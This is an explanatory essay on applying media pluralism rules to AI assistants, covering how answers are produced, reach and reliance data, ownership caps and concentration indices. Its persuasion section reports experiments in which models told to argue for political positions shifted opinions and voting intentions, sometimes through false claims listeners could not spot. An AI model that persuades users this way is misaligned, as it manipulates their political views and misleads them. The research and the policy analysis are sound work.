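# What media pluralism regulation implies for a market of AI assistants

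## What media pluralism rules protect and how an assistant produces an answer

Media pluralism means that a country's public has access to many independent voices and a wide range of views. Most democracies protect it by law. They limit how much of the press or broadcasting one owner may hold, require cable networks to carry certain channels, require broadcasters to give opposing sides a fair hearing, and fund public broadcasters. Legislators wrote these rules for newspapers, radio and television. People now ask AI assistants many of the questions they have relied on these media to answer. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok answer in conversation and can often search the web. They run on language models, which are software that has learned from a very large body of text how to produce more of it. Whether the older rules can apply to assistants depends on what the rules protect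 and how an assistant produces an answer.

### Why price competition is not enough

Competition law already restrains large companies, so media rules need a separate justification. The American legal scholar C. Edwin Baker, in *Media Concentration* (2002), based this justification on the difference between power over prices and power over the content on offer. Competition authorities that review a merger mostly ask whether the merged firm could charge more. Suppose only one radio station in a town carries news for a particular minority. If it overcharged its advertisers, another station could switch format and take the business, so a regulator who looks at price would find no problem, even though the minority has only one station carrying news for it.

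Baker's other example is a US federal law that lets two newspapers in one city, one of them failing, merge their business operations while keeping separate newsrooms. When such an arrangement ends, one paper usually closes. Ending it may also increase economic competition, because suburban weeklies can compete more easily with one surviving paper than with two that sell advertising together. A court in Hawaii held that an agreement to end one of these arrangements broke antitrust law. Baker thought the ruling made perfect sense as a defence of competing ideas but little sense on the usual economic view. A Californian court rejected a similar argument soon afterwards.

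In *Who Owns the Answer*, Marius Dragomir (2026) argues that, with automated systems too, a market can be economically competitive and still fail the public if the available voices depend on the same political patrons or serve the same interests. Many assistants are free and save time, so a consumer welfare analysis will tend to find little harm in them. European policy has long treated competition and pluralism as separate concerns. Afilipoaie and Ranaivoson recount in *The European Media Freedom Act* that the European Commission accepted in 1992 that general competition law could not replace limits on media ownership. The 2024 regulation of the same name requires member states to assess a media merger's effect on pluralism separately from the competition review.

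Baker's case also rested on the influence that media owners have over voters. A chain that owns one newspaper in each of fifty cities takes no choice away from readers, because the papers never competed for the same readers, but its owner can reach fifty electorates. Baker argued that owners have room to steer what their media publish because audience demand does not fully determine it. They do so mostly indirectly, by setting newsroom budgets, choosing editors, and occasionally intervening in ways that teach staff what to avoid. Influence over public opinion is therefore not distributed equally, as votes are. Baker thought complete equality of influence was probably the wrong goal, but wanted every group to have a real share and no individual to have far too much. On this view, a society disperses media power for the same reason it disperses votes, whether or not concentration is economically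 wasteful. The cautionary example was Silvio Berlusconi, who bought Italy's three main private television networks and, in Baker's account, used them to get himself elected prime minister twice. This capacity of one actor to shape public opinion is called opinion power.

Dispersal is also a safeguard. Several newsrooms competing to expose abuses will probably find more of them than one would, and a government or a company can buy or frighten a few outlets more easily than many. A third argument is that dispersal is likely to produce more owners who care less about profit and more about good journalism. Baker already wanted policy to favour such owners in 2002, and *Media Concentration and Democracy* (2007) presents this argument alongside the other two as a main reason for dispersal.

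Critics have two good replies. The first is about evidence. Afilipoaie and Ranaivoson quote the media scholars Harcourt and Picard, who wrote in 2009 that nobody had ever established an explicit link between concentration and less diverse content. That weakens the arguments about safeguards and quality, which are predictions, and Baker conceded that the safeguards depend on the facts of the case. It weakens the comparison with votes much less, because that comparison concerns who ought to hold power and would stand even if a monopolist published a wide range of opinion. The second reply comes from *Rationing the Infinite*, a critical review of the 2007 book, which raises the question of whether media are still a scarce resource to share out fairly now that anyone can publish online. Baker had given a partial answer in 2002: a revelation in an obscure outlet changes little until media that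 officials and the public take seriously repeat it. If that is right, the scarce resource is attention, which can concentrate on a few assistants as easily as on a few television networks.

### Kinds of pluralism and the four tools

Regulators pursue two kinds of pluralism, or diversity of views. External pluralism is diversity across a market, with many independent outlets each free to take its own position. A city has external pluralism if its three newspapers have different owners and one supports a new stadium, one opposes it and one is indifferent. Internal pluralism is diversity within one outlet, which must itself present a range of views, as when a public broadcaster invites both a supporter and an opponent of the stadium to its evening discussion. According to *Safeguarding media pluralism in the online environment* (Brogi and Albanesi, 2026), internal pluralism came first in Europe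 because the idea took shape inside public service broadcasting. External pluralism followed once governments opened the market to private companies.

The communications scholar Philip Napoli drew a second set of distinctions in *Deconstructing the diversity principle* (1999), which divides diversity into source, content and exposure. Source diversity concerns who produces the material. A newsstand that sells papers from five separate publishers has source diversity. Content diversity concerns what the papers contain, and it can be low even with five publishers if they all lead with the same news agency story. Exposure diversity is the range of sources and views a person actually encounters. A commuter who buys one paper and reads only the football pages has very little exposure diversity, even if the newsstand is well stocked.

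None of the three kinds of diversity guarantees the next. *Platforms and Exposure Diversity* (Ranaivoson and Domazetovikj, 2023) notes that European policy has largely focused on what is available, although diverse sources alone do not secure diverse output. *Diminished, Enduring, and Emergent Diversity Policy Concerns in an Evolving Media Environment* (Napoli, 2011) described policymakers as becoming less concerned with ownership and more interested in what individual users consume and produce. The Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, lists diversity of exposure alongside diversity of ownership, services and content in its *Media Pluralism Policy*, because people may never find or use what is on offer.

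Four tools do most of the work:

- Ownership limits cap the number of outlets, or the share of the audience, that one owner may control.
- Carriage and prominence rules oblige a distributor such as a cable network to carry certain channels (must-carry) and to make certain channels easy to find (prominence).
- Balance duties require a broadcaster to give a fair range of views on contested matters.
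- Public broadcasting adds an outlet that answers to the public, with a duty to serve all of it, in place of private owners.

Ownership limits regulate sources, balance duties regulate content, and prominence rules come closest to regulating exposure. All three also depend on a regulator being able to identify the relevant owner, outlet, distributor or programme, which is harder with an assistant.

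### One question, step by step

Take a resident who types "Should the city build the new tram line?"

Months before a user asks a question, the developer gathers a very large amount of text and trains a model to predict the next fragment of it. The result is the base model, the language model after this first and largest stage of training. It can draw on the usual arguments about trams from planning reports, newspaper archives and online forums, but it may contain nothing about this particular line. The developer's staff choose which text to include, what to filter out and how much of each language to use. Publishers also have some influence, since they can block the software that collects web pages or sell access to their archives. Dragomir reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has signed such agreements with Axel Springer and News Corp, while local and non-English journalism remains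 largely outside the paid deals. This matters for a question about a tram line, because the local paper is the outlet most likely to have reported on it. A newspaper's equivalent of the base model would be its clippings library together with everything its reporters learned before they were hired, while a cable network has no equivalent because it transmits programmes without being trained on them.

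The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. People write good answers, or compare two answers and mark the better one, and the training makes the kind of answer they favour more likely. (Another company may train the same model further for its own purposes, which produces a fine-tuned variant.) The developer writes the guidelines for these judgements, and so has the most influence over whether a question like the resident's tends to get a plain yes, arguments on each side, or a polite refusal to take a side. At a newspaper, the editorial line and the training of new staff serve this purpose, which fits Baker's picture of owners who govern through appointments and newsroom habits. Dragomir calls the shaping of a model's behaviour a form of "infrastructural editorial power", but notes that the teams who do it neither commission reporting nor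 follow a journalistic code.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the provider gives the model before the user's question. These might require several views on political controversies, or short answers, which can leave out less common arguments. The provider can change the system prompt for every user within minutes, whereas new fine-tuning requires another training run. A company that rents the model for its own product can usually add instructions too. The closest equivalent at a newspaper is a memo from the editor-in-chief, though newsroom staff might argue against it. Cable operators don't give such instructions to the journalists on their channels.

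Many assistants then run a search, a step called retrieval. The system turns the question into search queries, a search service returns a list of pages, and the system passes chosen passages to the model. Several parties share control of this step. The provider picks the search service and sets the conditions for using it, the service's engineers design the ranking, and publishers decide whether to let the software access their pages. The search might turn up the city's project page, the transport operator's press release, a local newspaper's investigation of the costs and a residents' petition. If only the first two reach the model, the answer can be one-sided even if every sentence in it is true. Dragomir also cites a five-language test in which Brantner and colleagues found that AI search engines surfaced political news differently depending on the language of the query. An assistant most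 resembles a cable network at this step, since a network's managers choose the channels and their order.

The model then writes the answer, using the question, the system prompt, the retrieved passages and what it learned in training. It produces the text one fragment at a time, usually choosing each partly at random, so two people who ask the same question can get different answers. Nobody at the company decides on this text or reads it before it appears, though staff have made some answers more likely than others through their choices at the earlier steps. The newspaper equivalent is the finished article, which a reporter wrote and an editor approved. The cable network again has no equivalent, since it transmits the programme as the channel made it.

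The last step is linking to sources. Product designers decide whether the answer shows its sources, how many and where. Links are the equivalent of attribution in a newspaper, such as "according to the city treasurer", or of the channel guide on cable. The resident can follow a link to the local paper's own account, but few people do. In a 2025 Pew Research Center study that Dragomir cites, users clicked a link inside Google's AI summaries in 1% of visits.

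### Where the comparison with older media breaks down

A cable network, a newsstand and a list of search results pass on texts that someone else wrote, whereas an assistant composes a new one. Brogi and Albanesi describe such systems as gatekeepers whose summaries affect both which stories people see and how those stories are framed. In Dragomir's view, earlier research on online platforms did not fully address the move from distributing content to generating it. A must-carry rule works because a channel reaches the viewer intact. In the tram example, the assistant merges four independent sources into one text, and the local paper's investigation may reach the resident as half a sentence, in words the paper did not choose, combined with the operator's press release. A newspaper also blends its sources into a single text, but it prints the same text for all its readers, so a rival, a regulator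 or a councillor can check it. The assistant's text may exist only on the resident's screen, and it is unsettled how far the law treats it as the provider's own speech.

Assistants also complicate the question of who counts as a separate voice, because the brand on the screen and the model underneath may belong to different companies. Apple turned to Google's Gemini models for its new Siri in June 2026, which Gulf News' *Apple bets on AI again* (2026) describes as outsourcing key iPhone AI features. Lovejoy's *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini* (2026) distinguishes the product from the underlying models. Microsoft holds a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, according to Dragomir, who warns that many products may rely on a small set of models.

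Two assistants built on one model are run by separate businesses but share much of what does a newsroom's work, the reverse of Baker's two newspapers, which shared a business but kept separate newsrooms. How much the assistants share depends on the steps above. Both rely on a base model trained on the same text, so any slant in that text can reach both, but each company may still do its own fine-tuning, write its own system prompt and set up its own retrieval. A resident who asks Siri about the tram line and then checks the answer with Gemini has consulted two brands that use the same family of models.

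## How much influence assistants have over what people know and think

Pluralism law limits opinion power, so the case for extending it to assistants depends on how much of that power they have. Their opinion power depends on reach, reliance and persuasion. Reach is the share of the public that gets information from assistants. Reliance is how far people accept an answer without opening the sources or consulting anything else. Persuasion is how far an answer changes what someone thinks. A source can have wide reach and little persuasive effect, or the reverse. The evidence on assistants is good for reach and patchy for reliance. The evidence on persuasion is plentiful, but nearly all of it comes from experiments.

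### Reach

The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, surveys about 2,000 people in each of 48 countries and territories every year. Its *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) reports that 10% of people use AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, compared with 54% for social media and video networks and 52% for television news. Use of chatbots for news doubled to 12% in Greece and 14% in South Korea, but did not grow in the United States, Britain, France or Germany. Britain's 4% was the lowest figure in the survey. A companion chapter, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), reports that only 1% of people named AI as their main source of news. Among the youngest adults, 17% use chatbots for news, compared with 5% of the oldest.

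On these numbers assistants are a minor news medium, but the survey probably understates their reach. It counted only standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and left out the AI summaries that Google places above its search results. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) found that 58% of a panel of American adults saw at least one such summary in a month. Google doesn't show the summaries for many searches about breaking news, but they appear on searches for the background to a story. Counting only news use also leaves out a good deal of what people learn from assistants. Someone who asks an assistant how rent control works may not think of the answer as news, even if it affects how they vote.

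User counts are far higher. According to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 185.6 million monthly users in the European Union in the six months to 30 September 2026. Search Engine Journal gives 159.1 million for the six months to 31 March, so the figure rose by about a sixth. The newer figure is more than four times the 45 million users at which a service qualifies as a very large online search engine. ChatGPT search received that status on 31 August. If every user were a separate person, about two in five EU residents would be using ChatGPT search.

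That condition is far from certain. OpenAI calculates the European figure only to comply with the law and warns against using it for anything else. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, OpenAI claims more than 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users worldwide, and it has also given a figure of 1.2 billion. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, OpenAI itself says that people with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once.

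User counts also don't measure what people ask about. According to United Nations University's summary of a large study of ChatGPT messages, practical guidance such as workout plans and tutoring makes up about 29% of use. Seeking information rose from 14% to 24%, and only some of that can concern public affairs. The Reuters Institute's 10% is therefore the better guide to current use for news. The European figure is more useful as an estimate of how many people could turn to an assistant when a political question comes up.

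### Reliance

Pew's study is the best evidence on whether people look beyond an AI answer, because it recorded what they did. The researchers obtained the browsing records of 900 American adults for March 2025, which contained 68,879 Google searches. They repeated the searches in April and found that 18% produced an AI summary. People clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on only 1% of visits, the figure Dragomir cites. They were also more likely to stop browsing after a page with a summary (26%) than after one without (16%).

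The summaries were short, with a median length of 67 words, and 88% of them cited at least three sources. Most readers thus had several sources within reach and opened none, which is the gap between available diversity and exposure diversity that Napoli described. (For publishers the missing clicks are also lost traffic and income.)

Pew's comparison does not prove that the summaries caused the whole difference in clicks. Google showed them on 60% of searches that began with a question word, but on only 8% of searches of one or two words. People who type a full question may want only a quick fact, with or without a summary. Some summaries may also have changed between March and April. Even without a summary, most searches ended with no click on a result, so most people were not reading sources carefully before AI either.

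In the Reuters Institute survey, 42% of people who get news from chatbots said they always or often click through to the original source, compared with 44% for search engines and 36% for social media. The chatbot figure ranged from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. The 42% is far higher than Pew's 1%, but both numbers can be right because Pew's is a share of visits, the survey's is a share of people, and the products differ. Survey answers also depend on memory and on what respondents think they ought to do, so the browsing records deserve more weight where the two conflict.

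Chatbot users in the survey were more likely than users of search or social media to say they had clicked to verify a story or learn about its source, which suggests some wariness. Among those who use chatbots for news, 44% trust the news they get there, compared with 17% of non-users. A third of users also ask the chatbot whether a news source is reliable, according to the Reuters Institute. Few readers ever asked one newspaper whether to believe another. An assistant that answers such questions can affect how much people trust every other news source in the market, including those they never read.

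### Persuasion

In an early experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some participants had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Their posts leaned the assistant's way, and so did their answers to an opinion survey afterwards. Because they were using the assistant to write rather than to debate, the experiment is closer to everyday use than most of the later work.

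*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in Science, reported much larger experiments, which tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated it again. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, the average combination of model, training and instructions moved opinion by 9.4 points. The most persuasive combination would move it by an estimated 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who were initially opposed. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, remained.

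The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information. Telling them to present facts and evidence worked 27% better than simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which had worried many commentators, added less than one point. Models were more persuasive when they made more claims, but they often made more errors too. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to explain the persuasion, since telling a model to invent information brought no significant gain.

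For pluralism, the most important result is that a developer's choices in fine-tuning can affect a model's persuasiveness more than the model's size does. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in the training OpenAI gave them after the base model stage were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. The researchers predicted a smaller gain, 3.2 points, from a hundredfold increase in the computing power behind a model. Another finding in the same paper points away from concentration. The researchers took a small, freely available model, added a system that picked its most persuasive replies, and got it to match an earlier version of GPT-4o. A small political group could do the same, though it could not easily gain an audience like ChatGPT's.

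Lin and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, 2025), studied candidates rather than issues. They randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two main candidates in a national election. In the American part, more than 2,300 people first rated Kamala Harris against Donald Trump on a 100-point scale, according to Science in Poland. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports that the models moved Trump supporters almost four points towards Harris, and moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to ten. About one in ten participants in those two countries changed how they said they would vote. David Rand, a senior author, told Scientific American that the American effect was not huge but was well above what one would expect from campaign adverts. Here too, the models that offered facts were the most persuasive,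 and they were prone to falsehoods, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

The newest experiments compare models with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 text conversations on British policy questions and charitable giving. On the policy questions, ordinary paid participants moved opinion by 4.7 points, elite competitive debaters by 8.3, and models by about 13, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for hours. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the models to the debaters' length and speed, the models lost their advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching.

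In further results from 2026, people could barely tell true claims from false ones, as the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether the listener felt lied to. Even a user who wants to be sceptical may therefore not know which claims to check, which makes the low click rates seem more serious. But the 2026 results also show that the effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a level not distinguishable from zero.

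### Comparison with Fox News

*The Fox News Effect* (2007), by Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan, is one of the best-known measurements of a single outlet's influence. Fox News, a conservative channel, launched in October 1996, and by the November 2000 election cable companies in about a fifth of American towns carried it. After accounting for other differences between towns, which ones had the channel looked largely random, so DellaVigna and Kaplan could compare voting in towns with and without it. Across 9,256 towns, they found that Fox News raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. They estimated that the channel had convinced 3% to 28% of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how the audience was measured.

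Lin and colleagues' figure of one in ten falls inside that range, but they asked people about their intentions minutes after a conversation, whereas DellaVigna and Kaplan counted votes. The effect DellaVigna and Kaplan found also came from people who chose to watch, often for months or years.

Suppose a tenth of the electorate, the share that uses chatbots for news in a given week, each had one conversation with an assistant, and all the assistants argued for the same side. Average opinion across the electorate would move by roughly 1.3 points based on the 12.9-point effect found straight after the conversation, and by 0.2 points based on the 1.9-point effect that remained months later. These are points on an opinion scale, not shares of the vote, so they do not convert directly into a Fox News effect. Still, they suggest that assistants used one-sidedly could have an influence of broadly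 the size that made Fox News a concern, even with today's modest reach. Small effects can matter in a close election such as that of 2000, when George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

### From experiments to ordinary use

The weakest assumption in that calculation is that assistants argue for a side at all. Researchers in the large experiments told the models to persuade, whereas a provider's normal instructions may tell them not to. Ordinary conversations can still have some effect. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) cite Potter and colleagues and Yousefi and Madsen as evidence that general-purpose chatbots can shift political views, and Yousefi and Madsen specifically studied chatbots that had not been told to persuade. They also cite Luettgau and colleagues (2026), who found that conversations with AI raise political knowledge as effectively as people's own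 internet searches. An assistant may therefore leave someone better informed than the campaign leaflet or social media post it replaces, and a fair estimate of its influence has to compare it with those sources.

Another difficulty is that the participants were paid. In the 2026 experiments the typical policy conversation lasted 14 minutes, and few people would spend that long debating policy with a chatbot unpaid. The experimental results also differ. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive or personally tailored AI messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The larger 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues also found that tailoring adds little, but it found GPT-4o 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message. The larger study is stronger evidence on the value of conversation,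 though neither study can show how often people will choose to have such conversations.

Other sources also dilute the influence of any one assistant. People who use chatbots for news tend to be heavy news consumers, with 38% belonging to the Reuters Institute's most engaged group, compared with 22% of all respondents. They use many outlets, so they are likely to come across a competing account. This protection would weaken if assistants spread to people who follow little other news. Repeated use could increase an assistant's influence. Someone may consult the same assistant every day for years, and researchers have not yet established whether many small shifts build up or fade as single ones do.

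The experiments also tested only open argument, which a listener can at least recognise as argument. None of them measured the effect of leaving out relevant information. An answer about the tram line that omitted the local paper's investigation would contain no argument, but it could affect the resident's opinion as much as an editorial would.

How much opinion power assistants have also depends on whether they lean the same way. If two equally popular assistants leaned opposite ways, each could change many minds while average opinion hardly moved. If they leaned the same way, their effects would add together, and a user who switched between them would meet the same slant. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that equal access to persuasive AI would not remove this problem, because the companies that build the models could still decide which positions the models can be used to argue for.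 Baker's worry about the owner of fifty newspapers is similar.

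## Ownership limits and what they would count in a market of assistants

The most direct legal response to an owner with fifty newspapers is to limit how much one owner may hold. To write such a limit, lawmakers define a market, such as all television in one country. They choose a unit to count, such as stations, households or viewing time, and set a threshold. They also decide what the regulator may do if an owner crosses it, such as refuse a licence, block a purchase or order a sale. For assistants, the choice of market and unit matters most, because it can put the same company far above or far below the threshold.

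### Caps in the United States and Europe

The US national television cap bars a company from owning stations that together reach more than 39% of the country's television households. A station counts as reaching every household in its area, whether or not anyone there watches it. The rule counts only half the households for UHF stations because their analogue signals were weaker, and this discount remained after analogue broadcasting ended. Congress set the 39% threshold by law in 2004 as a political compromise. News Corporation and Viacom had already passed the older limit of 35%, and the new one let both keep their stations.

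The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, voted on 6 August 2026 to repeal the 39% cap on national television ownership. The cap will lapse on 11 January 2027 unless a court intervenes. Under the final rule in the Federal Register (2026), the FCC will instead examine each large deal for its effect on local service, competition and viewpoint diversity. The FCC argues that Congress told it in 2004 only to "modify its rules", so it is free to modify them again. Butts (2026), in *Coalition Asks Appeals Court to Block FCC's Repeal of TV Ownership Rule*, reports that a group of unions and nonprofits regards the cap as a clear order from Congress. In late November the group asked the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to suspend the repeal. Two pay-television trade groups filed similar challenges in the D.C. Circuit, according to Jacobson (2026), in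 *As Expected, FCC Sued Over National TV Owner Cap Deletion*.

The FCC had already let Nexstar buy Tegna for $6.2 billion, although the companies expected their combined stations to reach 80% of households. In July the D.C. Circuit declined to block that approval (Law360, *DC Circ. Says It Won't Block FCC OK Of Nexstar-Tegna Deal*). Radio may be next, with a vote on its ownership limits due on 17 December (Jacobson, *TV Cap Lawsuits Offer Radio a Legal Preview*, 2026).

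The FCC cites radio as proof that case-by-case review works. Until Congress abolished the limit in 1996, nobody could own more than 20 AM and 20 FM stations nationwide. The FCC calls its experience since then positive. Over the following six years or so, Clear Channel grew from about 40 stations to about 1,200. The FCC can evidently be satisfied with case-by-case review even when ownership becomes far more concentrated.

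Germany measures viewing instead of reach. Under its Interstate Media Treaty of 2020, a company may run any number of national channels unless it gains "predominant opinion power". The law presumes this once its channels attract 30% of all viewing over a year. The presumption can apply from 25% if the company also dominates a related media market, or if its activities there give it as much overall influence as a broadcaster with 30%. A company over the threshold can sell channels, shrink its business in the related market, or give airtime to independent producers.

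Influence is hard to add up across different media. In 2006 the German regulator stopped the publisher Axel Springer from buying the television group ProSiebenSat.1, whose channels had about 22% of viewing. It treated the influence of Springer's newspapers, above all the tabloid Bild, as equivalent to additional television audience share, and reached a combined figure of about 42%. The Federal Administrative Court confirmed in 2014 that the regulator had been wrong to block the deal.

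Article 22 of the European Media Freedom Act, which has applied since August 2025, requires each member state to have its media regulator assess whether a merger would significantly affect pluralism and editorial independence. It sets no numerical threshold. The regulator must consider the online environment and whether the companies could survive without the merger. Afilipoaie and Ranaivoson doubt that Article 22 will change many outcomes. In most countries the media regulator's opinion does not bind the authority that decides on the merger, and the opinions of the European Commission and the new European Board for Media Services are not binding either. The few media regulators with a veto have rarely used it.

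None of these rules fits an assistant well. Anyone with an internet connection can open almost any assistant, so by the American measure every assistant, even one with no users, would reach nearly every household. The German measure is based on use and suits assistants much better, but the presumption starts from a company's television channels, and OpenAI has none. Article 22 covers only mergers that involve a media service provider. Afilipoaie and Ranaivoson describe the law as vague on when an online platform qualifies as one, and national ownership limits rarely cover platforms. In March 2025 xAI, the maker of Grok, bought the social network X, combining an assistant with a large channel for news and opinion. If the deal had come six months later, when Article 22 applied, a European regulator would first have had to decide whether X was a media service provider.

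Licences raise a bigger problem. Apple signed a contract with Google to put Gemini models into Siri. A question put to Siri may now get its answer from a Google model, but there was no merger to assess under Article 22.

### The failure of the Diversity Index

In 2003 the FCC tried to measure the diversity of a city's media with one number, the Diversity Index, which it calculated using a formula adapted from competition law. It wanted to relax several bans, including one that stopped the owner of a daily newspaper from owning a broadcast station in the same town, and needed to identify the cities where mergers would do the most harm.

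FCC staff used a survey of where people got local news to give television a weight of about 34%, newspapers 29%, radio 25% and the internet 12%. They divided each medium's weight equally among its outlets in the city, added up each owner's portions, squared those totals and summed the squares. A merger that raised the sum greatly would count as a threat to diversity.

In New York, the equal division gave a television station run by Dutchess Community College as much weight as the local ABC station, and more than the company that owned both the New York Times and a radio station. In *Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court held that to accept this ranking it would have to "abandon both logic and reality", and sent the new limits back to the FCC.

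The FCC's reason for the equal division was that audiences change, and a little-watched station still gives someone a place to broadcast a different view. But when the FCC weighed television against newspapers, it relied on evidence of what people used, and the judges saw no good reason to ignore such evidence when weighing one television station against another. They also objected that the FCC had included websites with no independent local news in the internet's weight.

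Giving every outlet equal weight would work even worse for assistants. Starting a television station takes a licence and a transmitter, whereas a student can rent a model and launch a chatbot in an afternoon. A regulator would therefore count thousands of voices, nearly all of them unused and many running on the same few models. Any workable count has to weight assistants by use and account for the models they run on.

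### Counting brands and counting models

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. A monopoly scores 10,000, while a market of a hundred firms with 1% each scores 100. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, a figure that is easier to picture than the index itself.

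Take a market of six assistants with shares of 40, 20, 15, 10, 10 and 5%:

40² + 20² + 15² + 10² + 10² + 5² = 2,450

The market is as concentrated as one with about 4.1 equal firms, which corresponds to a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of about 2,440. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated, so a merger here would already attract attention.

Now suppose that the 15% assistant and one of the 10% assistants run on the leader's model. The six brands and their users stay as they were, but the leader's model now produces 65% of the answers, and the other three models produce 20, 10 and 5%:

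65² + 20² + 10² + 5² = 4,750

That is equivalent to about 2.1 firms of equal size. The two licences have roughly halved the number of voices, and a regulator who looked only at brands would have missed the change.

The second figure overstates the loss, because assistants that share a base model can still differ in the later steps. The HHI has to count two products as either one voice or two. A measure that weighs voices by how similar their answers are could count such a pair as something in between. Without such a measure, 4.1 and 2.1 are best read as the upper and lower ends of a range.

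Shared models are common. Siri is one example, and another is Copilot, which Microsoft has built largely on OpenAI's models. Amazon's Alexa+, which launched in 2025, used Anthropic's Claude alongside Amazon's own models. Perplexity, a search assistant, built its Sonar model on Meta's freely available Llama. It has let paying users pick models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so a single brand can also contain several voices.

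Estimates of the assistants' market shares differ widely because firms count different things. TechRadar's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) gives figures from the data company Sensor Tower, which counts unique users across apps and the web. *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), by the marketing agency Momentic, counts visits to seven assistants' websites. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) combines web visits with app sessions for six assistants. The last two columns of the table are derived from the shares.

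| What is counted | Source | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | HHI | Equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate users, May 2026 | TechRadar | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | about 3,100 | 3.2 |
| Web visits, October 2026 | Momentic | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | about 3,970 | 2.5 |
| Web and app sessions, September 2026 | EconoTimes | over 81% | under 10% | under 10% | at least 6,560 | 1.5 |

The gap between the first and last rows probably means that ChatGPT's users open it much more often than users of rival assistants open theirs. The smaller assistants' shares also vary with the measure used. Grok had 15.2% of app use in Apptopia's data, according to Fortune (2026), but only 1.9% of the web visits that Momentic counted. DeepSeek had 3.5% of those visits, yet Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) lists it with ChatGPT and Gemini as the three apps that together accounted for nearly 90%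 of time spent in assistant apps early in the year. Much of this variation comes from differences between countries, so a national regulator would need national figures. Similarweb's *ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini vs Perplexity* (2026) concludes that usage does not fit neatly into a single market share.

Shares also depend on the subject. A company blog post by locaihost_data (2026), *Which AI chatbot does each industry depend on?*, found that ChatGPT supplied 83.5% of the visitors that assistants sent to a typical university site, but only 39.6% of those they sent to news sites. The evidence is thin because few users click a link at all, but it suggests that ChatGPT's lead may be smaller for news than for coursework. To apply pluralism law, regulators would need the shares for news and politics, which nobody publishes regularly.

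Adjusting these figures for shared models by adding Copilot's 0.7% of web visits to ChatGPT's share barely changes the HHI. But the tables leave out Siri because it has no website. Suppose Siri handled a quarter as many questions as the seven assistants together. Counting it as a separate brand would raise the market from the equivalent of 2.5 equal firms to 3.4. If Siri's share were added to Gemini's and Copilot's to ChatGPT's, the figure would be only 2.6, so nearly all of the apparent gain in diversity would come from a new brand using an existing model.

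Whichever unit is used, ChatGPT's share of the assistant market is above both the German threshold of 30% and the American one of 39%. But if the market is all news media, no assistant is close to either threshold, since only 1% of people in the Reuters Institute's survey named AI as their main source of news. The law's definition of the market would therefore determine whether a cap applied to OpenAI, before any debate about how much influence the company has.

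### Shares of attention

The economist Andrea Prat avoided this choice in *Media Power* (2018) with an index that starts from people instead of outlets. Each person has one unit of attention, divided equally among the news sources they follow, so someone who watches a single channel gives it the whole unit and someone who follows ten outlets gives each a tenth. An owner's attention share is the average portion it receives across all voters.

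Prat then works out how far an owner could swing an election in the worst case, where voters take every report at face value and the owner always backs the same candidate. Suppose the owner supplies a third of the reports each voter sees and the rest are honest. The other candidate then needs 75% of the honest reports to draw level, because two thirds of 75% is half of what voters see. The owner can thus overcome a margin of 75 to 25, or 50 points. In general, an owner with attention share *a* can overcome a margin of *a*/(1 − *a*), so an owner with half of all attention can decide any election.

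Unlike a count of users, the index depends on how many other news sources an assistant's users have. If 10% of voters use an assistant for news, each alongside four other sources, its attention share is 2% and it could overcome a margin of about 2 points. If 40% of voters use it, and half of those have no other source while the rest still have four, its attention share is 24% and it could overcome a margin of about 32 points. The audience is four times as large and the potential power about fifteen times as large, mostly because some users no longer use other sources. At present, people who use chatbots for news tend to follow many other outlets, so the first case is closer to reality.

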